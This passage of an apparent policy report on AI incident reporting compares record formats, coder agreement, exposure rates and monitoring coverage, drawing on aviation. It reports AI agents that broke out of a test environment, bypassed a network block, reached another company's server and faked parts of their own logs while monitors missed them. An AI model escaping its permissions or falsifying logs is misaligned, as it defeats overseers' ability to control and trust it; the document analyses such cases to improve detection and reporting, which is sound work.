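7. Require developers to plan fixes, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two would change the threshold, and together they would cover the Hugging Face break-in in both California and the EU. The fourth would help with counting, because the wiki's 3,103 agents are attributed to OpenAI based partly on how they identified themselves. The sixth responds to the fear of liability, probably the strongest practical objection to a wider rule.

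A requirement to report "near misses" would not be enough without a workable definition. Gomez and colleagues wrote eight criteria, including one for near misses, and applied them to ten incidents. Five qualified for international action, two qualified for a lower-level alert, and three were discarded. One of those three was an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison, which the researchers had themselves labelled a near miss. They were testing their own criteria, not the EU's or California's, but the result suggests that labelling an event a near miss doesn't by itself determine whether people will report it.

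A more precise trigger would describe something a developer can check, such as an agent reaching a computer outside its test environment without permission. This would cover the Hugging Face incident without anyone having to judge how close it came to a catastrophe. Airline analysts avoided a similar argument about near collisions by counting automatic terrain warnings. Harm that arises in conversation would need its own triggers. Legislators could keep a short deadline for deaths and serious damage, and give developers more time and legal protection to report less serious events.

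Even then, developers can report only what they notice. Küsters writes that OpenAI's monitoring system failed to detect the agents' activity before the Hugging Face attack, and that the activity came to light about two months later because heavy model traffic had caused an outage. Outside researchers found the wiki. A developer with better monitoring would report more of these events than a rival whose agents behaved the same way.

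## What an AI incident record must contain

An incident record needs enough detail for an analyst to compare it with a rival developer's. The formats proposed so far mostly agree on how to describe the harm, but they cover the model's safeguards and permissions much less well. Gaps there could distort a comparison as badly as the anaesthetic missing from Bayer's files.

### The OECD's 29 criteria

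The OECD's format is the most clearly meant for use across countries. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) built it from four sources: an OECD scheme for classifying AI systems, the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor of news stories and its portal for product recalls. They found 88 possible criteria in these sources, kept the ten that appeared in at least three, and then added 19 that supplied other important details.

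Reporters have to answer only seven of the 29:

- a title
- a description
- how the AI system relates to the incident
- who is submitting the report
- supporting material
- severity
- type of harm

The date, the country, the developer and the name and version of the AI system are all optional, so a report can meet the standard without identifying whose model was involved. An analyst could count such reports by type of harm but couldn't use them to compare developers.

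The OECD made few of its reporting criteria mandatory so that anyone can report an incident. A parent whose child got dangerous advice from a chatbot, for example, may not know which model produced it. The framework allows other organisations to make more criteria mandatory, and a pool run for developers should do so, since a developer normally knows which of its models was involved.

Twelve of the criteria are choices from a list, six are checkboxes, seven are free text, one is a date, and three combine a list with free text. Answers chosen from a list are easier to count, but a reporter can select several levels of severity, so the same event could be both an "incident" and a "serious incident". The name and version of the system are free text, so one model may be recorded under several names, as one lesion was in the SEND files.

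The list of ways an AI system can relate to an incident is harder to use consistently. It includes "direct cause", "contributing factor", "failure to act" and "human error", and reporters select all that apply. Suppose an engineer misconfigures a test environment and an agent uses the mistake to reach the internet. One developer might select "direct cause" because the agent acted. Another might select "human error", which in the OECD's definition includes incorrect configuration. Both answers are defensible, but the second developer's staff would appear more careless.

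### Templates for developers

In 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed components for mandatory incident reports. According to Sidhu and colleagues, these cover the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the surrounding context. CSET asks for more about the harm than the OECD does, including how often it occurs and whether anyone can remedy it. The technical data include system cards, in which developers describe a model's abilities and safeguards. A system card is useful background, but the model may have been running with different settings when the incident happened.

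Sidhu and colleagues also offer their own template. A developer files an initial report, then follow-up reports and a final one, all linked by an incident number. For each date and estimate of damage, the developer states whether the figure is known, estimated or unknown. Asterisks presumably mark the required fields, which include the model's name and version.

Reporters using the template are instructed to describe what the system did without explaining why, and to give suspected causes later. Keeping the two separate should help with pooling, because an analyst who disagrees with a developer about the cause can still use the description of what happened.

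However, the lists fit AI agents poorly. The options for intended use include facial recognition, medical diagnosis and hiring, but none covers an agent that writes code or tests computer security. The types of harm don't include unauthorised access to a computer. A developer reporting something like the Hugging Face break-in would have to choose "other" for the intended use and perhaps for the type of harm. Near misses are also hard to report, because the template requires a type of harm and has no option for "none".

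Companies have also started designing an exchange. On 4 August 2026, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft of the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The alliance has more than 120 members, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presents the draft as a request for comments, so its terms may change. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), participants would have to disclose certain mishaps involving agents and keep detailed records of what went wrong. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the draft sets deadlines, such as 72 hours to notify customers.

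SAFE would accept confidential reports of near misses as well as incidents. Its reviews would examine the model, its safeguards and tools, the environment it ran in, monitoring, human operations and the supply chain, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. This list is closer than the OECD's criteria to what is needed to compare developers.

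A review that broad would need the prompts, a trace of the agent's steps, its tool calls (requests to other software) and its permissions. Developers should save this evidence immediately, because they may later overwrite logs or change settings. They can work out the cause afterwards, so the first notice to customers will often contain only part of the final record.

Saving the logs may not be enough, since OpenAI's agents faked parts of theirs before the Hugging Face break-in. Sidhu and colleagues recommend storing logs in a form that reveals unauthorised changes, but this can't correct an entry that was false when the agent wrote it. A separate record of network traffic would provide a check on the agent's entries.

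Raw prompts can also contain private information about users, who can sometimes be identified even after their names are removed. Like airlines, developers could keep the raw evidence on their own servers and share a coded summary. The summary would have to contain everything needed for a fair comparison, because analysts at rival companies could not look up what it left out.

### Safeguards and permissions

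The most detailed fields for safeguards come from a format for reporting attacks on AI systems. For *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2026), Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues asked twelve experts in mid-2024 what they would want in a report. In the resulting format, reporters record which security measures were in place, how they were configured and whether the attacker got round them. They can also record the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user's message. ETSI, a European standards body, chose the format as the basis for a reporting standard.

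The format uses separate records for incidents and for the vulnerabilities behind them. One vulnerability can be linked to several incidents, and one incident to several vulnerabilities. Analysts would be able to count either incidents or vulnerabilities from the same data, so there would be much less need to choose a counting method in advance.

| Information | OECD | Sidhu and colleagues | Bieringer and colleagues |
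|---|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Free text, optional | Required | Free text |
| Date | One date, optional | Start, detection and end | One date or a range |
| Type of harm | List, required | List, required | Listed types, described in text |
| Cause | List with free text, required | List and free text, required | Linked vulnerability and method of attack |
| Autonomy | List of levels, optional | Free text | No field |
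| Tools and permissions | No field | Free text on connected tools | Free text on who could access the model and data |
| Safeguards | No field | Free text | Free text on measures, settings and fail-safes |

All three formats have fields for the model, the date, the harm and the cause, but none records an agent's permissions well enough for comparison. The security format's "access" field mainly shows how an attacker could have got in, and the format doesn't yet cover AI agents or the use of AI to attack others. Bieringer and colleagues are working on an extension for agents.

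Free-text descriptions of safeguards are hard to compare, even when they are accurate. One developer might write "content filter on" and another "input and output classifiers at default settings". These could be the same safeguard or two different ones. A list of safeguard types would help, with fields for whether each was on, whether it raised an alert and whether the model bypassed it.

An incident record needs separate entries for what the developer allowed the agent to access and what the agent actually reached. Suppose agents at two developers each contact an outside server, but only the first developer had allowed internet access. Only the second agent escaped its restrictions, yet if both records contained only "agent contacted outside server", the two events would look the same.

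An incident record needs to state which safeguards were on, as well as the model's name. OpenAI had switched off its safeguards for the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and an analyst who didn't know this might expect the same behaviour from models that customers use. The main model involved was also unreleased, so it had no public version to look up. Developers would need to give an internal build number and use it consistently.

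These three formats also lack a field for how the developer learned of the incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. If outsiders discover most of one developer's incidents and few of another's, the first developer is probably missing more incidents, and its total is less reliable.

Adding fields makes a report harder to complete. Some of the experts who saw the security format found it bureaucratic and said it asked for things reporters wouldn't know or wouldn't want to share, so Bieringer and colleagues let reporters omit any field. That may be sensible for a first report, but a pool in which every developer omits different fields would have the same problem as the SEND searches that needed several fields at once. A short list of compulsory fields covering safeguards and permissions would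 be more useful than a long list of optional ones.

### Sorting by cause or by harm

A record's categories come from a taxonomy, and AI incidents have several competing ones. In 2025 a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. This incident would be a recognition error in a taxonomy of causes and a loss of liberty in a taxonomy of harms.

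| Taxonomy | Sorts by | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) | Cause | The system's goal, its technology and the technical failure |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Cause | Who or what caused the event, whether it was intentional, and when it happened |
| CSET harm taxonomy | Harm | Tangible or intangible harm, and whether it has happened or may yet happen |
| MIT domain taxonomy | Harm | One of seven areas of risk, divided into 24 smaller ones |

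GMF lets the people who assign its categories mark a cause as "known" or "potential". This matters because most public records come from news stories, which rarely explain a technical failure. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed its two taxonomies to classify risks and now also uses them to classify incidents.

A pool can record both cause and harm, as aviation does. Sidhu and colleagues argue that several taxonomies can be useful together because they help answer different questions. The AI Incident Database follows this approach and hosts all four. But nobody has applied any one of them to every incident in the database, so even a simple count by cause would leave some out.

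Sidhu and colleagues don't explain why the coding is incomplete, but the workload is one likely reason. The database had more than 1,500 entries by July 2026, according to Bieringer and colleagues. Perset and colleagues count 70 criteria in the CSET taxonomy and 18 in GMF. Applying the CSET taxonomy to every entry would take about 105,000 judgements, or twice that if two people coded each entry.

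Missing information is probably another reason. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 public reports of incidents involving children, so a small team can code this many with a short scheme. But 112 of the reports lacked the detail needed to say what kind of harm an individual child had suffered. Information would presumably be missing more often if the scheme also included the technical cause of each incident.

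Categories also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues point out that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a taxonomy of AI methods from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If the editors add new categories, somebody has to recode the old incidents, or the counts from before and after the change won't be comparable. Developers who file their own reports could supply facts that journalists don't have, but they would still need to agree on what the categories mean.

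### Measuring whether coders agree

The usual test is to have two people code the same incidents separately and compare their answers. The share of matching answers can be misleading, because two people who mostly choose the same common category will often match by luck. Chance-corrected measures allow for this. One of them, Cohen's kappa, is:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

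A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Suppose two coders sort 100 incidents into "harm" and "near miss". In both of the invented cases below, they agree on 88:

| | Harm is common | Both categories are equally common |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "harm" | 84 | 44 |
| Both say "near miss" | 4 | 44 |
| They disagree | 12 | 12 |
| Observed agreement | 88% | 88% |
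| Agreement expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.76 |

In the first case, each coder says "harm" 90 times. By chance they would both say "harm" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and both say "near miss" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree 82% of the time. They actually agree only slightly more often than that. Of the 16 incidents that at least one coder calls a near miss, both coders agree on only four, so a pooled count of near misses would depend heavily on who did the coding.

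Jiao and colleagues measured agreement on 150 of their incidents before the two coders discussed them. They used kappa for a yes-or-no question and Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, for the categories:

| What they coded | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Category of harm | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.73 |
| Main failure behind the harm | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.67 |
| Whether to flag a plausible worst case | Cohen's kappa | 0.58 |

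By convention, an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones. Harm was easier to classify than cause, probably because reports usually contain more detail about what happened to the child than about why it happened.

The weaker agreement on causes affects one of the study's main breakdowns. Among 447 incidents of sexualisation or sexual exploitation, the coders attributed 138 to a "contextual norms violation" and 78 to "governance noncompliance". The boundary between these two categories was among those they agreed on least, and moving 31 incidents from the first to the second would reverse their order. The coders settled their disagreements by discussion, but a different pair could have settled them differently. Jiao and colleagues rightly treat their findings about causes as provisional.

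Bieringer and colleagues report a mean Jaccard index of 0.71 for their security format, with a range of 0.65 to 0.78. The index is the number of labels that both coders used divided by the number that at least one of them used. If two coders each give an incident ten labels and eight match, the index is 8/12, or 0.67. The index doesn't correct for chance, so 0.71 is not equivalent to an alpha of 0.71. Chance matches are probably less common with open-ended labels than with two fixed categories, but nobody has calculated how much they affect the index.

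The test was also very small, with three of the format's designers coding five incidents. People who hadn't helped write the definitions might agree less. The designers disagreed most about harm, which Bieringer and colleagues attribute to two of the three having much less background in the subject. Agreement between ChatGPT and the human coders was about 0.55. If that is the same index, ChatGPT matched the humans on about seven labels in ten, compared with about eight in ten among the humans.

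Disagreement between coders would do more damage in a pool, because the coders would work for rival companies. Suppose two developers each have the same set of 100 incidents: 30 are clearly the model's fault, 30 are clearly due to bad configuration, and 40 could be either. If the first developer attributes the ambiguous ones to configuration and the second attributes them to the model, the first will report 30 model failures and the second 70.

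Before pooling their data, the developers could all classify the same set of anonymous incidents. This would show which categories they use differently, in time to rewrite the definitions. They could also have one panel classify every incident, as ICAO does for accidents, though the panel would have to see enough of each company's evidence to judge the cause.

### An illustrative record

The invented record below describes an agent that leaves its test environment. It combines useful fields from the proposed formats with fields for permissions, safeguards and detection.

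| Field | Illustrative entry | Type of value |
|---|---|---|
| Record | A-0031, first follow-up report | Number and list |
| Trigger | Agent reached an outside computer without permission | List |
| Start | 4 March 2026, estimated | Date and certainty |
| Detection | 9 March 2026, known | Date and certainty |
| End of unauthorised access | 9 March 2026, known | Date and certainty |
| How the developer found out | Employee reading network logs | List |
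| Stage | Security test before release | List |
| Model | M-3, internal build 0412, unreleased | Identifier |
| Permissions | Run code: yes. Change files: test folder only. Internet: no | List, with a value for each |
| Access reached | Internet; one file on another company's server | List and number |
| Safeguards | Refusal of hacking requests: off for the test. Network block: on, bypassed. Live monitor: on, no alert | List, with a status for each |
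| Extent | 12 agents, one outside organisation | Numbers |
| Harm | Unauthorised access: occurred. Injury: none. Cost: unknown | List and certainty |
| Contributing factors | Agent exceeded its permissions: known. Faulty network settings: known | List and certainty |
| Vulnerability | V-0007, also linked to incident A-0024; earlier fix failed | Record numbers and list |
| Exposure | 2,000 test runs with these settings | Number and unit |
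| Evidence kept | Prompts, agent traces, tool calls, permission settings, network logs | List |
| Description | Agents used a flaw in a software download server to reach the internet, then opened a file belonging to another company | Free text |

If this record had only the OECD's seven compulsory fields, it would include the description, the harm, the severity and perhaps the "direct cause". If a second developer's agent opened an outside file in the same way while all its safeguards were on, the two reports could look almost identical.

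The fuller record shows that the first developer had deliberately turned off the model's refusal of hacking requests. An analyst could exclude the incident when estimating how the released product behaves, but still compare it with other tests run under the same conditions. The bypassed network block would be relevant to both the estimate and the comparison if customers' agents relied on the same block.

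## Counting exposure so that reports become rates

Incident records, even complete ones, only provide a count of incidents. To calculate a rate, an analyst also needs to know how much activity each developer had, including the runs in which nothing went wrong. Aviation's two main international bodies still publish different accident rates, even though flights are much easier to count than AI activity.

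### The harmonised accident rate

In September 2010, ICAO and IATA agreed with the US Department of Transportation and the European Commission to exchange safety information. *Analysis of Newly Harmonized Data Confirms Global Priorities* (Jackman, 2014) describes how ICAO and IATA then aligned their accident definitions and methods to produce a harmonised rate, starting in 2011.

*Harmonised Accident-Rate Reporting* gives the rate as accidents per million sectors, where a sector is one flight, from take-off to the next landing. The rate covers scheduled and unscheduled commercial flights by aircraft weighing more than 5,700 kg, including ferry flights, which reposition an aircraft. It uses ICAO's Annex 13 definition of an accident.

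Werfelman (2013) reports that the harmonised rate fell from 3.6 in 2011 to 2.4 in 2012. ICAO also kept its traditional method, which gave a rate of 3.2 for 2012, according to Flight Safety Foundation. That is a third higher than the harmonised rate.

The choice of method can also change which region looks safest. For 2013, the harmonised criteria gave 103 accidents, while ICAO's criteria, which cover only scheduled flights, gave 90. Jackman reports that the Middle East had the second-highest harmonised rate of five regions, at just under four accidents per million departures. By ICAO's method, it had the lowest rate, at 1.8. The region has so few flights (about 1.3 million departures even in 2023) that one or two extra accidents can change its rate substantially.

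Both organisations still publish rates by their own criteria. These are the figures for 2025 from ICAO and IATA (2026):

| | ICAO | IATA |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 85 | 51 |
| Flights | 38 million | 38.7 million |
| Accidents per million flights | 2.2 | 1.32 |
| Which flights count | Scheduled commercial | Scheduled and unscheduled commercial |
| Damage needed | Major structural damage, whatever the cost | Major structural damage costing over $1 million or 10% of the aircraft's insured value, or loss of the aircraft |
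| Injury needed | Serious | Fatal |

The two flight totals differ by only about 2%, so nearly all of the gap comes from which accidents each organization counts. If turbulence breaks a passenger's leg but leaves the aircraft undamaged, ICAO counts it as an accident and IATA doesn't. Such cases are common. Turbulence was the largest category in ICAO's *Safety Report* (2024), with 24 of the 66 accidents in 2023.

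IATA's written definition requires an accident to meet all of its criteria, including both damage and a death. But only eight of the 51 accidents were fatal, so in practice IATA must count accidents that involve either one. A rival organisation that applied the definition literally would get a much lower rate.

Rates can change after publication too. IATA (2025) originally reported 46 accidents in 2024 and a rate of 1.13 per million flights, which implies about 41 million flights. IATA then revised its accident definition and flight data, and its *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) gave 54 accidents, 37.9 million flights and a rate of 1.42 for 2024. On the revised basis, the rate fell to 1.32 in 2025, but someone who compared that figure with the original 1.13 would conclude that flying had become more dangerous.

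### Choosing a unit for AI

A flight is a good unit of exposure for airlines because most accidents happen near its beginning or end. In 2013, 73% of the accidents in the harmonised data occurred during take-off, approach or landing. A long flight has one of each, just like a short one, so a rate per mile would make long-haul airlines look safer than they are.

Miles are a good measure of exposure for self-driving cars because a car can crash at any point on a journey and its owner can read the distance from its records. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) calls autonomous vehicles the one AI domain largely without the exposure problem, since regulators can compare crashes per million miles across companies. But a car has fewer chances to hit a pedestrian in a million miles of empty motorway than in a million miles of city streets, so a fair comparison also needs the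 type of road.

Other uses of AI have no agreed unit for counting exposure. In hiring, Santoro writes, an estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, but nobody knows how many individual decisions AI shapes. In medicine, he writes that hospitals could count every output of a model, every clinical decision made with its help, or every patient encounter in which it is active.

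Suppose a hospital has two harmful events in 1,000 patient encounters, which involved 5,000 assisted decisions and 200,000 model outputs. The rate is 2 per 1,000 encounters, 0.4 per 1,000 decisions or 0.01 per 1,000 outputs. If a second hospital had the same patients and the same harm, but its software produced twice as many outputs because it generated more background scores, its rate per output would be half as high.

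For general AI systems, the best unit depends on how the event arises:

| Unit | Events it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Harm that builds up in one person, such as dependence on a chatbot | Some people use a system for a minute and others all day |
| Sessions (single conversations or tasks) | A harmful answer to a request | Sessions vary in length, and developers may divide them differently |
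| Tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) | Errors scattered through text, such as invented references | A wordier model looks safer |
| Tool calls | Misuse of a tool, such as deleting a file without permission | One call may read a line of text and another may run a whole program |
| Agent-hours (one agent running for one hour) | A break-out or other event that can happen at any point in a long task | A faster agent does more in an hour |
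| Test runs | Events during evaluations | The conditions may be unlike those of ordinary use |

Agent-hours are probably the best of these for break-outs, but they can mislead when models get faster. Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking out during a task that takes two hours. Its rate is 0.5 break-outs per million agent-hours. If a new version carries the same risk per task but finishes in one hour, the rate doubles to 1, although customers who give it the same tasks face no more risk. Developers could avoid this confusion by reporting both hours and tasks, as drug companies do when they report liver abnormalities per subject and per subject-year.

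The exposure must also come from the same kind of activity as the incidents. The Hugging Face break-in happened in a test with safeguards off, so counting it against the hours that customers' agents ran would give a rate that describes neither the test nor the product.

Each AI developer would need to break down its exposure by type of use, because comparing developers on a single total could mislead, as it can with airlines. In 2025, airlines on the register of IATA's safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights, compared with 2.55 for other airlines. But the audited airlines fly mostly jets and the others mostly turboprops, which had about four times the accident rate of jets. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the aircraft rather than how well the airlines operate. Two AI developers could differ in the same way if one mainly sold coding agents and the other mainly sold chatbots.

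Finer divisions make rates less stable because each group has a smaller total. Turboprops from the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet countries, had no accidents in 2024 and four in 2025. Their rate rose from zero to 64.86 per million flights, so they must have made only about 62,000 flights in 2025. A small AI developer's rate could swing similarly after one bad week.

### Two developers with the same true rate

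Exposure corrects for how much activity there was, but a developer can report only what it notices. The number of reports to expect is:

expected reports = true rate × exposure × share detected × share reported

Santoro points out that if reported harms double, systems may be failing more often, reporting or detection may have improved, or deployment may have doubled. Each explanation corresponds to one term of the formula, and a count alone can't distinguish between them.

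Suppose two developers' agents both break out at a true rate of 2 per million agent-hours. The first developer runs more agents and has much better monitoring. Both report every break-out they detect:

| | Developer A | Developer B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate per million agent-hours | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent-hours | 10 million | 5 million | 2 |
| Break-outs that occur | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Share detected | 80% | 20% | 4 |
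| Reports | 16 | 2 | 8 |
| Apparent rate per million agent-hours | 1.6 | 0.4 | 4 |

The raw counts make A look eight times as dangerous as B. Dividing by agent-hours reduces this to four times, and the rest of the difference comes entirely from A's better monitoring, since B misses four break-outs in five. A customer who relied on the apparent rates would choose B despite its worse monitoring.

If both developers publish the share of incidents they detect, an analyst can divide each reported rate by that share to recover the true rate, which is 2 in both cases (1.6/0.8 and 0.4/0.2). Developers therefore have to report monitoring coverage alongside exposure.

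The correction can't recover the break-outs that B missed, however. B's record provides only as much information as 1 million fully monitored hours, while A's provides as much as 8 million. A's estimate is based on 16 events and B's on two, so if break-outs occur independently, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 1.1 to 3.2 for A and 0.2 to 7.2 for B.

Poor monitoring weakens a clean record in the same way. If B had reported no break-outs in 5 million hours, the rule of three would seem to put an upper limit of 0.6 per million hours on its rate. If B detected only 20% of break-outs, the limit would be 3 per million, which is higher than the true rate in the example.

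ICAO and IATA can mostly ignore detection when they count accidents, but not when they count events that are easier to miss. IATA says that reports of GPS spoofing, in which false signals mislead an aircraft about its position, rose by 193% between 2023 and 2025. Flights increased by only about 7%, so traffic explains little of the rise. Spoofing probably became more common, but crews may also have become better at recognising it, and more airlines may have sent in reports.

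### How much monitors miss

The share of its incidents that a developer detects depends on how much activity its monitors cover and how many of the incidents in that activity they catch. If Developer B's monitors cover 40% of agent-hours and catch half the break-outs in those hours, it detects 20% of all its break-outs. Developers should report the two figures separately, since B could improve the first by extending its existing monitors but would need better monitors to improve the second.

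In practice, monitors miss many incidents. In the cloud-service study that Sidhu and colleagues cite, automated monitors reported 61.7% of incidents and people reported the other 38.3%. The monitors' true share was probably lower, because the total excludes incidents that nobody noticed. If 250 incidents went unnoticed for every 1,000 known ones, the monitors' share would be 617 out of 1,250, or 49%.

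The study covered incidents in cloud services, so its percentage may not apply to agents that break rules. Customers soon complain when a service stops working, but they may never learn that an agent copied a file it should not have opened. Sidhu and colleagues also note that signs of an incident may be spread among cloud providers, partner companies and application developers, so none of them sees all the evidence.

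A developer can estimate the detected share by staging violations and counting how many its monitors catch. If it stages 50 unauthorised file transfers and the monitors flag 40, the estimate for that kind of violation is 80%. Someone outside the monitoring team should design the tests, or the team may tune its monitors to the examples. Staged violations may still be easier to catch than those of an agent that fakes its own logs, as OpenAI's did.

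A developer can also estimate its total number of incidents from the overlap between two ways of finding them. Suppose automated monitors find 40 break-outs and people find 25, including ten that the monitors also found. The monitors therefore found 40% of the break-outs that people found. If they also found 40% of all break-outs, there were about 100 in total. The developer knows of 55, so it has missed about 45.

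This method assumes that the two searches are independent. If both tend to find the most obvious break-outs, they will overlap more, and the estimate of the total will be too low. The method also requires each incident's record to list every search that found it, but a developer might record only the first.

The share of detected incidents that a developer reports is harder to check from outside. A developer that fears a lawsuit may leave out an incident it detected, and its published monitoring figures would look just as good. An auditor could compare a sample of the developer's internal alerts with the reports it filed, provided that the auditor and developer apply the same reporting threshold.

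### Getting usage figures from rivals

Airlines lose little by letting others count their flights, since they advertise most of them to sell tickets. IATA takes its totals mainly from OAG, a supplier of airline schedules, and ICAO estimates departures where governments haven't provided them. Flights by small aircraft are harder to count. Jackman reports that ICAO had good records of these aircraft's accidents but struggled to learn how much they flew.

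AI developers have stronger commercial reasons for secrecy. A rival could estimate a developer's revenue from its agent-hours and prices. A breakdown by type of use would also show which products were growing and where to compete. Developers that release a model's weights can't supply a full total, because anyone can then run the model on their own computers.

Outsiders are trying to fill the gap with estimates. Santoro advises a project by the AI Incident Database, MIT FutureTech and Arcadia Impact that aims to estimate the rate of each type of harm and the scale of deployment. It uses these estimates to sort incident types into phases, from rare, through rapid expansion, to endemic. Rough figures may be enough for this, since a tenfold rise in harm stands out even if the estimate of usage is wrong by half. They would be much less useful for comparing two developers whose true rates differ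 by 30%.

Developers could instead give exact figures to a trusted organisation, as US airlines do with MITRE, and let it publish only the rates. But this would not keep usage secret if the number of incident reports were public. Anyone who knew that Developer A had 16 reports and a rate of 1.6 per million agent-hours could divide the reports by the rate and get 10 million hours.

The organisation could publish one combined rate for all the developers and privately tell each developer how it compares. This works better with many developers than with few. If only two took part and the total number of incidents was public, each could work out the total hours and subtract its own to find its rival's. Publishing usage in broad bands would also help, but a band of 5 to 10 million hours leaves the rate uncertain by a factor of two.

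## What an AI evaluation result must record

A developer that keeps its usage figures secret may still share its test results, and whoever runs a test knows how many runs there were. But a score depends on much more than the model, and most evaluators publish scores without the details a rival would need to interpret them.

### How one model gets two scores

A typical evaluation run has five steps:

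1. The evaluator picks a version of the model and a way to run it, either through a company's online service or on the evaluator's own computers.
2. The harness takes an item from the test, such as a question or a longer task, and turns it into a prompt.
3. The model responds under settings such as temperature, which controls how much its answers vary between attempts.
4. The harness finds the answer in the response and scores it.
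5. The harness combines the scores for all the items, usually by averaging them.

A different choice at any step can change the result. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, a language model that Meta released in 2023. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, it scored 63.7% with the HELM harness and 48.8% with lm-eval-harness. A rival model that scored 55% would look better or worse than LLaMA depending on which of these scores it was compared with.

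IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that results from nominally identical evaluations can differ by up to 20 percentage points.

### A shared format for results

Every Eval Ever is a schema and a public database of evaluation results. It comes from the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who study AI evaluation. Each record describes one run in five blocks:

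| Block | What it records |
|---|---|
| Source | Who produced the result, whether they ran the test or copied the score from a paper or website, and whether they also developed the model |
| Model | The developer, the model's name, and the online service or local software that ran it |
| Configuration | Settings such as temperature and maximum answer length and, for agents, the tools and test environment |
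| Results | The score, its uncertainty, the metric, and whether a lower score is better |
| Item-level data (optional) | A separate file with every prompt, response and score, including an agent's tool calls |

Contributors can fill in these blocks using the project's converters, programs that translate the logs of three common harnesses (HELM, lm-eval-harness and Inspect AI) into the shared format. Volunteers have written other converters for public leaderboards. Validation software then checks that each record has the required fields, with values of the right type.

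Few fields are required, because Batzner and colleagues wanted to include old results whose details nobody can recover. If two valid records conflict, the database keeps both, so it can hold LLaMA's two MMLU scores, each with the name of its harness. Nobody can overwrite a record. A correction goes into a new record, and the old record then points to it.

The project's rule is to leave an unknown setting blank instead of assuming a default, but one converter doesn't treat missing scores the same way. When an item from lm-eval-harness has no numeric score, the converter records a zero and marks the answer as wrong. On a test of harmful output, where lower is better, a missing score would look like a perfect one.

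A field was included in the schema only if somebody already reported it, most contributors thought it necessary for interpreting or reusing a score, and they expected others to be able to report it. This keeps the schema practical but favours details that evaluators already publish.

### What the pooled records revealed

By May 2026 the database had about 230,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks (standard tests). The results had arrived in 31 formats, and most lacked basic settings. The inference platform, the service that ran the model, was missing or "unknown" in 98% of all rows. When Batzner and colleagues weighted the 31 formats equally, they found that an average of 27% of rows named the platform and 23% gave the temperature. The platform is missing so much more often across all rows because about 71% of the results come from alphaXiv, a website about research papers.

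Model names were inconsistent too. The list of the 25 most-tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", each with about 600 results. Anyone searching for one spelling would miss about half of that model's records, just as toxicologists missed lesions that other laboratories had named differently.

EvalEval's July 2026 *Review summary* lists 79 open comments on the schema. One user complained that nothing distinguishes an average over several tests from the result of one test. An analyst who averaged all of a model's rows could count some results twice.

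Sometimes the same name covers different quantities. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and engineers use it to check whether compressing a model has damaged it. The calculation divides the model's total error on the text, its loss, by the length of the text:

perplexity = e^(total loss / length)

Some programs calculate perplexity per token and others per word. For Llama-2-7B, Batzner and colleagues report a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word from the same total loss. If an engineer measures the original model per word and a compressed copy per token, and the copy scores 6, compression will seem to have improved the model when it has made it worse.

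This mismatch is easy to fix if the record includes the unit the program used. The two figures imply a ratio of about 1.28 tokens per word, which anyone can use to convert between them.

### Rerunning old tests

Batzner and colleagues also reran fourteen HELM benchmarks on three small models and compared their scores with the official ones, item by item. The scores agreed closely in most of the 42 comparisons. The exceptions show how much detail an evaluator needs to reproduce a result.

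One benchmark asks whether two shop listings describe the same product. The official run and the rerun each had 1,000 items, numbered the same way, but they had no items in common. A newer version of a software library had reordered the data, so the harness drew a different sample. An analyst who matched items by number would have compared answers to different questions. Batzner and colleagues noticed the mismatch because they matched items by a code calculated from the text of each question and its correct answer.

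A fault in the setup caused one model, Pythia-6.9B, to score zero in the official results of a reasoning benchmark, which looked like evidence that the model couldn't reason. Each answer began with a line break, and the harness was set to stop reading at the first line break, so it recorded the answers as blank. In the rerun, which used different software to run the model, the answers were not blank and some were correct.

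On a test of factual knowledge, each model's official and new scores matched on about 92% of items. The test uses a high temperature, so some disagreement is normal. Much of the agreement could also be chance, as it could when two people code incidents. If a model had a 4% chance of answering each item correctly, two independent runs would agree on about 92% of items. The two runs also differed slightly, since the official records hold one answer per question and the new ones hold five.

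### Flagging scores that may not be comparable

*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) presents a website, built on Every Eval Ever, that warns readers about such problems. The site adds descriptions of the benchmarks and shows four things about each result: whether the settings needed to repeat the test are recorded, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether it can be compared with other scores.

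For the comparability signal, the software groups reports of the same model on the same metric. If the scores differ by more than 5%, it flags the group and lists the recorded settings that differ, such as the temperature or the number of worked examples in the prompt.

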